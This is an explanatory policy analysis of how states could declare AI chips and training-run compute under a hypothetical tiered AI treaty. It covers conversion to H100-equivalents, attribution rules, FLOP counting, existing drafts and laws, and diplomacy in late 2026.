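# State Declarations of AI Compute and Training Runs as a Basis for Treaty Tiers

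## Treaty tiers, declarations and automatic reclassification

In treaty practice, a declaration is a report that a state makes to an international body about its own holdings, production and past activities. Several arms-control and environmental treaties rely on such reports. Under some proposals for a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI), states would also declare their compute, the computing power that developers use to build and run AI systems. The treaty would sort its members into tiers, give heavier duties to states with more compute or larger models, and move a state up once its declared figures passed a set threshold. No such treaty exists, so any account of how one would work is design analysis that draws its evidence from older treaties.

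Self-declared figures are useful because a government can demand company records, search customs data and enter its own military sites, which no international body can do uninvited. The drawback is that each state's duties depend on the figure it supplies.

### Chips, training runs and FLOP

The AI models at issue are very large collections of numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that sets them. Software repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures the error in the output and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. A training run is the whole of this computation, whether it produces a new model or substantially changes an old one. Ordinary processors would take far too long, so developers use specialised chips that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and house them by the thousand in data centres.

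A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP performed. A state's stock of chips shows how fast it could compute, but not how much computing it has done. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip with a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in a number format common in training. A chip with half that peak speed counts as 0.5 H100-equivalents.

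Simple multiplication links the two quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of the peak achieved × time

Training runs reach only part of their chips' peak performance. At a third of peak, 100,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

### Why compute stands in for capability, and where it fails

Governments worry about what a model can do, but researchers generally regard tests for dangerous capabilities as an immature science, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals. Training compute is easier to measure and tends to rise with capability, a pattern known as scaling laws, so it can serve as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

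Compute is also a practical basis for treaty tiers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief that gives the view of independent scientists and not of the UN, notes that large data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and that chips cannot be copied like files. Supply is also concentrated, with TSMC making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

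Lawmakers have already used compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as carrying "systemic risk", and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26. Most treaty proposals set lower thresholds. Among those that Scholefield and colleagues compare, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would start at 10^21 FLOP, Tolga Bilge at 10^23, Robert Trager and co-authors at 10^24 and the campaign group PauseAI at 10^25. At a third of its peak speed, a single H100 would pass 10^21 FLOP in about five weeks, while 100,000 of them would take three and a half days to reach 10^25.

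Nearly all these thresholds apply to models. Development above the threshold requires oversight, and some proposals add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory may develop models, and a third, above which development is banned. Placing states in tiers also requires adding up the compute that everyone in a country holds or the models they have trained, and assigning duties to the government. The proposals give much less guidance on how to do this.

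One known weakness of the filter is that algorithms improve. If new methods halve the compute that a given capability requires, a state with 50,000 chips can do what once took 100,000, but a fixed threshold leaves it in the lower tier. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who wrote a study of training-compute thresholds, think a review every couple of months may be necessary.

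Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards the attempts that succeed. It uses compute both to generate the attempts and to adjust the parameters. Scholefield and colleagues note a disagreement over whether a threshold should cover only the initial stage, known as pre-training, or also later enhancement and everyday use of the model. A rule about training runs has to specify which of these count, whereas a rule about chips held does not, because it counts every chip regardless of use. A chip rule therefore also counts chips that never train a large model.

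A developer can also split one run across several sites, which is known as distributed training. Three states with 40,000 H100-equivalents each would all be below a threshold of 100,000, but a company that rented all three stocks and could make them work together would be training on 120,000. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction to get around checks that rely on the location or shipment of hardware.

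Some researchers would add other measures for these reasons, but the proposals keep compute largely because no alternative is obviously better. The number of parameters tracks training compute but is harder to monitor, there is no standard measure of the quality of training data, and developers find it hard to predict a model's capabilities before they train it.

### An invented treaty with a line at 100,000

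Suppose a treaty has two tiers. States in the lower tier submit one declaration a year. States with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents on their territory are in the upper tier, and they must also admit inspectors and give notice before any large training run. The threshold and duties are hypothetical.

If state X declares 92,000 one year and 104,000 the next, automatic reclassification moves it to the upper tier on the date the treaty fixes, without a vote. The rule is appealing because it prevents X's allies from blocking the change and its rivals from hurrying it. But the classification then depends entirely on the declared figure, whereas a conference that votes can discount a figure it does not believe.

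Automatic reclassification does not remove politics entirely. If the parties lower the threshold to keep pace with better algorithms, some states will change tier without buying any new chips, and they will know this when the parties decide on the revision.

The rule puts X in the right tier only if the declaration is accurate, complete and timely. A declaration can fail one of these requirements and still meet the others. Suppose X actually holds 104,000 H100-equivalents, made up of 50,000 H100s and 60,000 domestic chips, each equivalent to 0.9 of an H100.

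X's declaration is accurate if everything in it is correct, and complete if it includes everything X should declare. If X lists every chip but undervalues the domestic ones at 0.8, the declaration is complete but inaccurate, and X stays in the lower tier with a total of 98,000. If X uses the correct conversion but leaves out a data centre of 7,000 H100-equivalents that its defence ministry runs, the declaration is accurate but incomplete, and the total is 97,000.

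Timeliness is easier to overlook. Suppose the treaty requires states to declare their 31 December holdings six months later, and X holds 98,000 on that date while adding 4,000 a month. X crosses the tier threshold in mid-January. In June it declares 98,000, which is accurate and complete for the reference date. A year later it declares 146,000. By then X has spent more than seventeen months in the wrong tier without misreporting anything.

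Errors of six or seven per cent matter this much only because X's holdings are close to the threshold. A state with a million H100-equivalents would stay in the upper tier even if it declared only half of them, and a state with 2,000 would stay in the lower tier even if it declared 20,000.

### Checking against the rules and checking against the world

Checking a declaration can mean two different things. One is comparing it with the reporting rules, to see whether X used the agreed conversion table, filled in every category, added up correctly and explained the change since last year. Treaty bodies call this expert review, and it would catch the 0.8. It would probably miss the defence ministry's data centre, because the declaration omits the site and so gives reviewers nothing to examine. They might notice the omission if another figure, such as chip imports, didn't fit.

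Finding that data centre requires checking the declaration against outside evidence. Inspectors can count chips on site or compare a state's total with manufacturers' sales records. Electricity use is another possible check. The Lowy Institute's September 2026 commentary *AI needs trust* cites early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other computation. A declaration can pass expert review and fail this kind of check, or the reverse. For example, one with untidy paperwork but a correct total would do badly in expert review and well on inspection.

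The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another, and says that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside oversight. Chips with built-in verification would take some years to develop and spread, and expert estimates for such hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. In the meantime, the board expects compute-based verification to begin with other techniques, including self-reporting and cryptographic audit trails.

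The board also describes a middle course, in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The company supplying the computing power would confirm the notification before granting access. This gives a second account of the run, but it helps less when the developer owns its data centres, because both accounts then come from the same company.

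A treaty needs more outside checking when states have more to gain from declaring false figures. The Lowy Institute commentary argues that, under a cap on training compute without verification, each signatory has reason to assume the worst of the others and cheat in turn. A tier is milder than a cap. If the upper tier added only paperwork, few states would lie to avoid it, but more would lie to avoid inspections of military data centres.

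Existing treaties rely on states' own reports and outside checks to different degrees. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to declare chemical weapons and certain industrial plants, and lets international inspectors visit them. Under the UN climate agreements, countries calculate their own greenhouse-gas emissions, and expert teams review the calculations against shared methods. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out substances that damage the ozone layer, relies on yearly national figures for production and consumption. Whether a developing country qualifies for a slower schedule depends partly on its own consumption figure. Under nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency combines each state's accounts of its nuclear material with measurements by the agency's inspectors.

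### The state of international agreements in early December 2026

No treaty requires states to declare their chips or training runs. Most of what governments have produced on AI safety in recent months is voluntary.

The broadest recent text is the French-led *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), published on 9 November. Canada, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain endorsed it, as did companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Global News, the non-binding text covers a common framework for managing risk, the responsibility of everyone involved in AI, and the sharing of information about serious threats. Signatories also said they would work towards a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format. The repository would partly resemble a declaration, but it would compare models rather than count national stocks of chips. Florian Martin-Bariteau,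 a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow up.

The presidents of the United States and China, the countries whose figures would matter most, agreed in September on a means of communication about AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By mid-November, an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents was still not operational, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Even a working mechanism would carry only news of emergencies, not a yearly account of holdings.

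Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that, days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The two governments are thus competing over compute, which is what a compute declaration would reveal.

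Washington is also wary of the institutions that such a treaty would need, such as a body to receive and review declarations. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said the United States would press members of the G20, the group of large economies, not to establish new AI oversight bodies. The American alternative so far is an accord with companies, which does not require any state to report to another. Under the dates set on 3 December, the signatories are to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

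Britain is instead seeking a G20 compact on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that he wanted one during Britain's presidency in 2027, with independent verification of AI development among its principles (*The Straits Times*, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Few people know what form the compact would take, according to a Politico analysis that enikos.gr relayed in early December (*«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*).

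The longest-running talks on a binding AI instrument give little reason to expect quick agreement. After more than a decade of discussion about autonomous weapons, a UN conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to continue talks until 2028 without committing to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

Researchers and campaigners have also drafted treaties. Miotti and Wasil have published a draft that would prohibit dangerous AI above a compute threshold, and Bilge has published the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development above a compute threshold if audits found the risk unacceptable. On 18 November, Martin and Kelly (2026) claimed in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that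 governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited.

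## What a declaration would count

A state could declare the chips it holds, the training runs under its authority, or both. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction in its list of what an AI agreement might restrict: data centres above a set computing capacity, and training runs above a set number of FLOP. Either declaration depends on counting rules. States have to agree how to convert different chips into one unit and which state each chip belongs to. For a training run, they also have to agree which of the developer's computations are part of it. Published drafts supply some of these rules, but they were written for bans and inspections, so the examples below that apply the rules to tiers are invented.

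### Adding up different chips

A state's holdings in H100-equivalents are a sum over every type of chip it has:

holdings = sum over chip types of (number of chips × peak speed of that chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

If State A has 40,000 H100s and 20,000 newer chips that each run 2.5 times as fast, it declares 40,000 + 50,000 = 90,000 H100-equivalents. This is below the invented treaty's threshold of 100,000, so State A is in the lower tier. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, put total world capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, of which State A would have only about 0.6%.

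Adding up the computing power of declared chips is easy once everyone agrees on their peak speeds, but each chip has several because it can work with numbers of different lengths. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on the more precise 16-bit ones. Analysts use different formats to convert chips to H100-equivalents. The most detailed draft treaty appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. The draft defines an H100-equivalent as 989 × 10^12 operations per second in 16-bit format. It also allows a measure that multiplies speed by the length of the numbers, so that one 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit ones.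 Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their peak 8-bit speed.

All these methods give the same answer for a chip that runs twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. But suppose State A's newer chips are 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit format and run at the same speed in 8-bit, while an H100 doubles its speed. An 8-bit rule would count each newer chip as 1.25 H100s, and State A's total would fall from 90,000 to 65,000.

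The number format used to measure chip speed seems to affect how countries' totals compare. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey that covers an estimated 10–20% of world capacity, divides each chip's speed in the shortest format it supports by the H100's 8-bit speed. On that basis, the Chinese machines in the survey came to 110,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025. The survey also gives their combined speed as 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP per second, apparently in 16-bit format, which equals about 190,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. The same calculation raises the American total only from 850,000 to about 920,000, probably because more of the Chinese machines use chips without a faster 8-bit mode. A government that wanted to declare a low figure could therefore argue for the format that produces one.

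Speed is also only one of the properties that matter. Memory limits how large a model a chip can hold, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which data move between memory and processor, often limits how quickly a trained model can produce answers. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP) think tank, says that Nvidia's H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 and is essentially a "memory-heavy version" of it. A rule based on speed therefore counts an H200 as exactly one H100, even though it has six stacks of newer memory where the H100 has five, which IFP says makes it better at running trained models.

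The table shows how other measures would affect State A, first with its actual chips and then with H200s in place of its 40,000 H100s. The ratios to the H100 are rounded. They are 1.75 for the H200's memory and 1.4 for its bandwidth, and are assumed to be 1.8 for memory and 2 for bandwidth on the newer chips.

| Measure | State A's actual chips | With H200s instead of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 90,000 | 90,000 |
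| Memory | 76,000 | 106,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 80,000 | 96,000 |
| Average of speed and memory | 83,000 | 98,000 |
| Higher of speed and memory | 90,000 | 106,000 |

Scher and colleagues use a version of the last row to decide which groups of chips need monitoring. A group qualifies if it exceeds the speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes, so ten H200s, at about 140 gigabytes each, are enough. The memory limit is meant to stop developers from training a model across many small groups of chips. The draft still treats speed as the most relevant single measure. For a national total it's probably the right one, because adding memory would also require justifying how much weight it gets. But if only speed is counted, State A could swap every H100 for an H200 without changing its declaration.

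All of these measures rely on manufacturers' ratings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China by rated speed, but that this rating may not reflect real performance. Epoch AI also warns that chips with the same H100-equivalent figure have different strengths and weaknesses. A treaty could set the ratings in advance in an official table of chip types. Such a table is feasible, since Epoch AI already publishes data on more than 180 AI chips. But a new chip would have no agreed value until the treaty body added it.

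The parties also have to decide when a chip enters the sum and when it leaves. Sales records include chips that nobody has installed yet, as Epoch AI notes of its own data. Scher and colleagues treat broken and surplus chips as working until the treaty body has certified their destruction. Suppose State A installs new chips worth 15,000 H100-equivalents and retires old ones worth 8,000. It now has 97,000 in use, but under this rule it would declare 105,000 and be in the upper tier until the certificates arrived. The rule is hard on honest states, but without it a state could write chips off on paper and go on using them.

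### Whose chips they are

A treaty could assign a chip to the state where it is located, the home state of the company that owns it, or the state whose developers use it. These are often three different states. Suppose State A has 90,000 H100-equivalents on its territory, 30,000 of them in a data centre that a State B company owns and a State C lab rents. State B has another 80,000 at home and State C another 75,000, all owned and used by domestic companies. If the threshold is 100,000, no state crosses it when chips are counted by location, but State B crosses it when they are counted by owner, and State C when they are counted by user.

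| Test | State A | State B | State C | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 90,000 | 80,000 | 75,000 | none |
| Ownership | 60,000 | 110,000 | 75,000 | B |
| Use | 60,000 | 80,000 | 105,000 | C |

The world total is 245,000 in every row, but depending on the test, the upper tier contains no state, State B or State C. If the treaty let each state choose its own test, the total could also be wrong. If State A reported by location, State B by ownership and State C by use, the rented data centre would be counted three times and two states would move into the upper tier. If State A reported by ownership and the other two by location, the data centre would not be counted at all.

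Even a single test that everyone applies has gaps and double counts. Location is the easiest to check, because an inspector can visit a building. But a lab in State C can train a large model abroad without adding to State C's total. If State A hosts the machines, it could face inspections and paperwork for hardware it has little power to direct. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites research showing that judging a state's control by where its data are located can overstate it, since control also depends on ownership and supply chains. If States A and B count on different dates, chips shipped between them could appear in both declarations or in neither. Scher and colleagues propose that states give 14 days' notice of every transfer and wait for approval, with sender and receiver both working through the treaty body.

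An ownership test would concentrate the heavier duties in very few states. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so the United States would have to declare most of the world's AI compute, including chips in other countries. Many host states would drop to a lower tier. The test would also lead to disputes over a company's nationality. If State B's company holds the data centre through a subsidiary registered in State A, both states could plausibly claim the chips. If it used a holding company in a state outside the treaty, neither state would have to declare them.

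A test based on use comes closest to governments' main worry, who is building powerful models. It would also produce very different totals from a test based on ownership, because most leading developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI mainly rent theirs from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, while much of Google's compute goes to outside customers or to parts of the company other than its AI lab.

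Counting chips by user is difficult because use changes constantly. If State C's lab rents the 30,000 chips for half a year and a lab in State D rents them for the other half, both states would declare 30,000 under a rule based on peak use, and 15,000 each under a rule based on the annual average. Idle chips would not be counted because they have no user. Outsiders can also only estimate use. Epoch AI gives its figures with a range of uncertainty, but a tier threshold needs a single number. Since publishing *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* in September 2026, Epoch AI has kept separate counts of the chips that companies have sold, own and use.

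Location is probably the best basis for the tier because it gives the figure that is most stable and easiest to check. The drafts also lean toward location. Scher and colleagues make each state responsible for chips within its "jurisdiction", and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) refers to chips in the state's territory. A declaration could still name the owner and main user of each large site. States B and C would then see their companies' names in State A's declaration, and the treaty body could ask them about it. Scher and colleagues let customers in states outside the treaty rent monitored chips in member states, but mention a ban on this as a possible further step.

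### The size of a training run

A training run may last only a few weeks, while data centres stay in place from one declaration to the next. To declare a run, a state would multiply the number of chips, the run's length in seconds, the peak speed per chip and utilisation (the share of peak speed that the run achieves). Suppose a lab in State A uses 20,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second each. At full speed the chips would perform 1.56 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40% utilisation the figure is 6.2 × 10^25, and at 30% it is 4.7 × 10^25. If the treaty sets its threshold for training runs at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the run would exceed it at just over 32% utilisation, and a state that had to guess could honestly choose a figure above or below that.

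There is little published guidance on utilisation. Scher and colleagues use 50% for a small cluster and call it "realistic but optimistic". At 50%, State A's run would come to 7.8 × 10^25. The developer can measure its own utilisation, but the government then depends on the developer's records for the most important number.

One way round this is to calculate the operations from the model's design and the settings of the run. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, which sets out an industry body's principles for measuring training compute, calls this method more precise and often preferable. It also accepts a rougher method, which multiplies the days of chip use by the chips' peak speed. Read literally, that method leaves out utilisation and would put State A's run at 1.56 × 10^26. This is far too high for a declared total, but the method makes a good first filter, because if the peak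 figure is below the threshold, the run must be too, whatever its utilisation. The Forum similarly suggests using the rough method to screen runs and the precise one only for cases that need it.

The total also depends on the number format the chips use. The Forum would count every operation equally, whatever its format. Scher and colleagues count the total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so 8-bit operations count in full. An H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers is about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation, the same 20,000 chips would then perform 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP over the same 90 days, and the run would pass the threshold at any utilisation above 16%. If a declaration gives chips, days and utilisation but not the format, the total could be wrong by a factor of two.

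The Forum's margin of error is small by comparison, since it would accept only approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Even this matters near a threshold, because a developer whose run took 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP could report 4.95 × 10^25 and stay within that margin. A treaty could avoid the problem by requiring states to round up.

### Which operations belong to the run

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) counts every operation in the training process, but this leaves open where that process begins and ends. MIRI concedes in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that technical ambiguities remain in how to count FLOP.

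Reinforcement learning is the hardest case, because part of the work changes the model and part only runs it. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, and they name reinforcement learning as an example. The definition may not include the compute that generates the model's attempts, since the parameters stay fixed during that step. If a developer spends 4 × 10^25 FLOP on pre-training, 0.3 × 10^25 on adjusting the parameters during reinforcement learning and 0.9 × 10^25 on generating the attempts, the total is 4.3 × 10^25 without the attempts and 5.2 × 10^25 with them. The treaty's threshold of 5 × 10^25 falls in between. The Forum's principles do not mention reinforcement learning. Since the model learns from the attempts, leaving them out would understate the run, and the gap would grow as developers moved more of their compute to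 this stage.

The compute used to produce synthetic data, meaning training examples generated by another model, appears not to count under the definition in Scher and colleagues' draft, because producing the examples does not change any parameters. A developer could spend 2 × 10^25 FLOP on producing examples and 4 × 10^25 on training with them, and declare only the 4 × 10^25. If the compute for producing examples did count, reusing them would lead to double counting. Three models trained on the same examples would each carry the full 2 × 10^25, so the declarations would include 6 × 10^25 FLOP for work that took only 2 × 10^25. The developer could also buy the examples from a company abroad, in which case the compute behind them would belong, if anywhere, in another state's declaration.

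Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually for a narrower purpose and with much less compute. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that predate the agreement. They explain that a treaty can only hope to prevent large modifications of these models, because there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025 and people can already download many of them. Their limit applies to each run, and in the articles that set it they do not specify whether successive runs on the same model add up. If they don't, ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each be allowed, even though together they would use nine times the limit.

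Fine-tuning also raises the question of whether a state's tier should reflect the compute used to train the original model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Scher and colleagues. If a university in State A adds 5 × 10^22 FLOP, does State A declare a model of about 5 × 10^24? If it does, almost any state with a competent laboratory could quickly reach that figure by downloading the model and training it a little further. If it doesn't, State A gains the capability without declaring most of the compute behind it. Declaring the added compute and naming the original model would at least show how much training State A did and which model it started from.

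The drafts differ more on failed and abandoned runs. The Frontier Model Forum leaves out versions of a model that the developer discards, because nothing from them goes into the finished model. For the same reason, it leaves out recomputation, in which chips repeat some calculations to save memory. Scher and colleagues include large searches for good training settings if those searches update a model's parameters. If a developer trains 20 trial models at 10^24 FLOP each, discards them all, and then trains the final model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the total is 4 × 10^25 FLOP under the Forum's rule and 6 × 10^25 FLOP with the search included.

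The Forum wants to measure what the finished model can probably do, so wasted compute is irrelevant. A treaty body that wants to know how a state's chips have been used needs to count that compute, because it appears in the chip and electricity records. Leaving out discarded runs also creates a practical problem. A developer that abandons a run after 7 × 10^25 FLOP still has the partly trained model and can resume training later, so whether it has really discarded the run depends on its intentions. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring developers to report a run before training starts, with an estimate of its total compute. A run that later fails has then already been declared, although the figure may be too high.

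A run can also cross borders. Suppose State A's lab carries out half of its 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP run at home and half on rented chips in State C. If each state declares only the computation on its own territory, each reports 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP and neither reports a run above the threshold. Dividing the run equally between the two states gives the same result. The writer Dror Poleg uses equal division in a chart of national shares of training compute, where a model linked to several countries counts equally towards each. That suits shares that must add up to 100%, but it's the wrong rule for a threshold. It would be safer for both states to declare the whole run under a shared reference number. Adding up all national figures would then count the run twice, which does no harm if a state's tier depends on its largest run rather than the sum of its runs.

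### What the drafts would have states register

Scher and colleagues would require each state to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents within its jurisdiction and move it into facilities declared to the treaty body. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, the state would submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It would update the register at least every 90 days. In the example of State X, the state held too many chips for seventeen months before its yearly declaration revealed the excess. Updates every 90 days would have revealed it within about three months.

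The draft sorts training runs into three bands. States and companies can train models with less than 10^22 FLOP without reporting them. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report the run in advance, with the code, the data and the estimated FLOP, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing. Runs above 10^24 FLOP are banned.

A parallel version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is looser in some respects. Article II defines clusters by speed alone, regardless of the chips' memory. Under Article IV, a reported run counts as approved if the international agency neither responds within 30 days nor extends the period. The agency would also keep declared runs confidential unless it found a violation, whereas Scher and colleagues' treaty body would share the information with the United States and China.

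None of these figures would work as tier thresholds, because they would put any state with a moderately large data centre in the top tier. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit format, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. State A's 90,000 H100-equivalents, if they could work together at the same efficiency, would pass 10^22 in under two minutes and 10^24 in about three hours. Scher and colleagues do give the United States and China a special position, but by naming them as the initial members of the council that runs the agreement. Later membership does not depend on a compute figure.

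The limit of 16 H100s is the most disputed number in the draft. One objection is that it is far too low. At 50% utilisation in 16-bit format, 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to perform the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of the largest recent training runs. Even if better methods cut the compute required by a factor of ten, 64 H100s would still need about 50 years. MIRI replies that the limit has to support the ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is far below today's largest. Sixteen H100s working in 8-bit format take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, long enough that someone might notice, but 64 would take about half a year. The disagreement is therefore about whether a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is dangerous enough to forbid. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and it chose a low figure for that reason.

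A better argument against a limit of 16 is that it would be hard to enforce. MIRI says clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They chose 16 partly because lower limits would be even harder to enforce, although they say the limit might have to fall to eight.

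A tiered treaty can set a higher registration limit, because small clusters matter to it only through their total. The limit determines how many sites a state would need to hide a useful amount of compute. To keep 10,000 H100-equivalents off its declaration, a state would need at least 625 sites if it had to register every site with more than 16, but only ten if the limit were 1,000. State A has declared 90,000, so hiding another 10,000 would be enough to reach the threshold. A limit of around 100 would force it to spread them across about 100 sites, and clusters of that size are at the edge of what Scher and colleagues think authorities could find.

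Baker's 2023 outline, which he presents as an illustration and not a policy proposal, comes closest to a pure declaration. States would tell an international organisation the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifiers of their most advanced AI chips, and update this information as it changed. They would keep chips suitable for data centres in a few kinds of declared place, such as data centres and storage sites, except when in transit between such places. The outline has no FLOP limits and leaves open exactly which chips to include.

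Two features of Baker's proposal would suit a treaty with tiers. States would report specifications chip by chip, so the treaty body could convert them into H100-equivalents itself, and a state could not undervalue its chips by choosing a favourable ratio. States would also declare the machines that make advanced chips. These machines add nothing to current holdings, but declaring them would give the other parties some warning that a state's total is about to rise.

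## How governments would gather the figures, and what poorer states lack

Companies own most of the chips that a government would have to declare under a compute treaty, and they hold the chip-by-chip details that Baker's outline calls for. The government therefore needs a domestic law that requires companies to hand over those details. Several such laws exist, but lawmakers wrote them to learn about powerful models rather than to count a country's hardware.

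### From company records to a national total

State A has 90,000 H100-equivalents on its territory. Suppose the State B company's data centre holds 30,000 of them, a domestic cloud company 35,000, a national laboratory 15,000 and the defence ministry 10,000. To calculate the total, an official in State A must know who holds chips and have the legal power to make them disclose how many. The official then converts each chip type to H100-equivalents using the treaty's table, removes double counts, adds the government's own machines and submits the total.

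An error at any step ends up in the declaration. If the laboratory rents 2,000 of the cloud company's chips and both report them, State A declares 92,000 chips instead of 90,000. If the defence ministry refuses to answer, State A declares 80,000, and a law about companies will not help because it does not apply to the ministry.

The United States already had a law it could use, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a rule proposed by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, describes how the bureau used that power in January 2024. It sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, powerful models. Such a survey reaches only the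 companies an agency already knows about. A state without a comparable statute would have to pass one before its first declaration, and that could easily take longer than the 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow for the first register.

### What companies already have to report

Under the EU's AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) specify that the notice contains an estimate in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the company arrived at it. Developers book their computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to make the estimate before the main pre-training run starts. A company whose estimate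 is below the threshold must keep track of its compute afterwards.

The guidelines also settle, for EU purposes, several counting questions that the treaty drafts leave open. A company generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data that it keeps private. If it generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, publicly available synthetic data and recomputation that saves memory.

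In distillation, a new model learns from a "parent" model, and a declared compute figure can also leave out the compute that trained the parent. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a parent model that it never sells and 8 × 10^24 to train a smaller model that learns from it. The smaller model is below the EU AI Act's threshold, and because the Act's duties concern models that companies put on the market, the developer may not have to notify the Commission about either. A treaty that copied this rule would miss most of this compute.

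Companies can choose their own method as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. An estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore acceptable for a run that actually takes 1.2 × 10^25, even though the estimate is below the EU threshold and the run is above it. The Commission allows a wider margin than the Frontier Model Forum's 5%, partly because companies make some estimates before training has finished. A treaty could accept a rough figure in advance and require a corrected one afterwards, when the developer has records of the run.

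The guidelines describe two methods. One multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilisation and the time, as in the earlier examples, and the Commission's own worked examples assume 50% utilisation. The other works from the model's design. For some large language models the formula is roughly:

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 20,000 H100s 52 days at 40% utilisation. An official who has the figures for both the model and the chips can check whether they roughly agree without visiting the data centre. This method of estimating FLOP works only for models that use all their parameters on every token, and many recent models don't.

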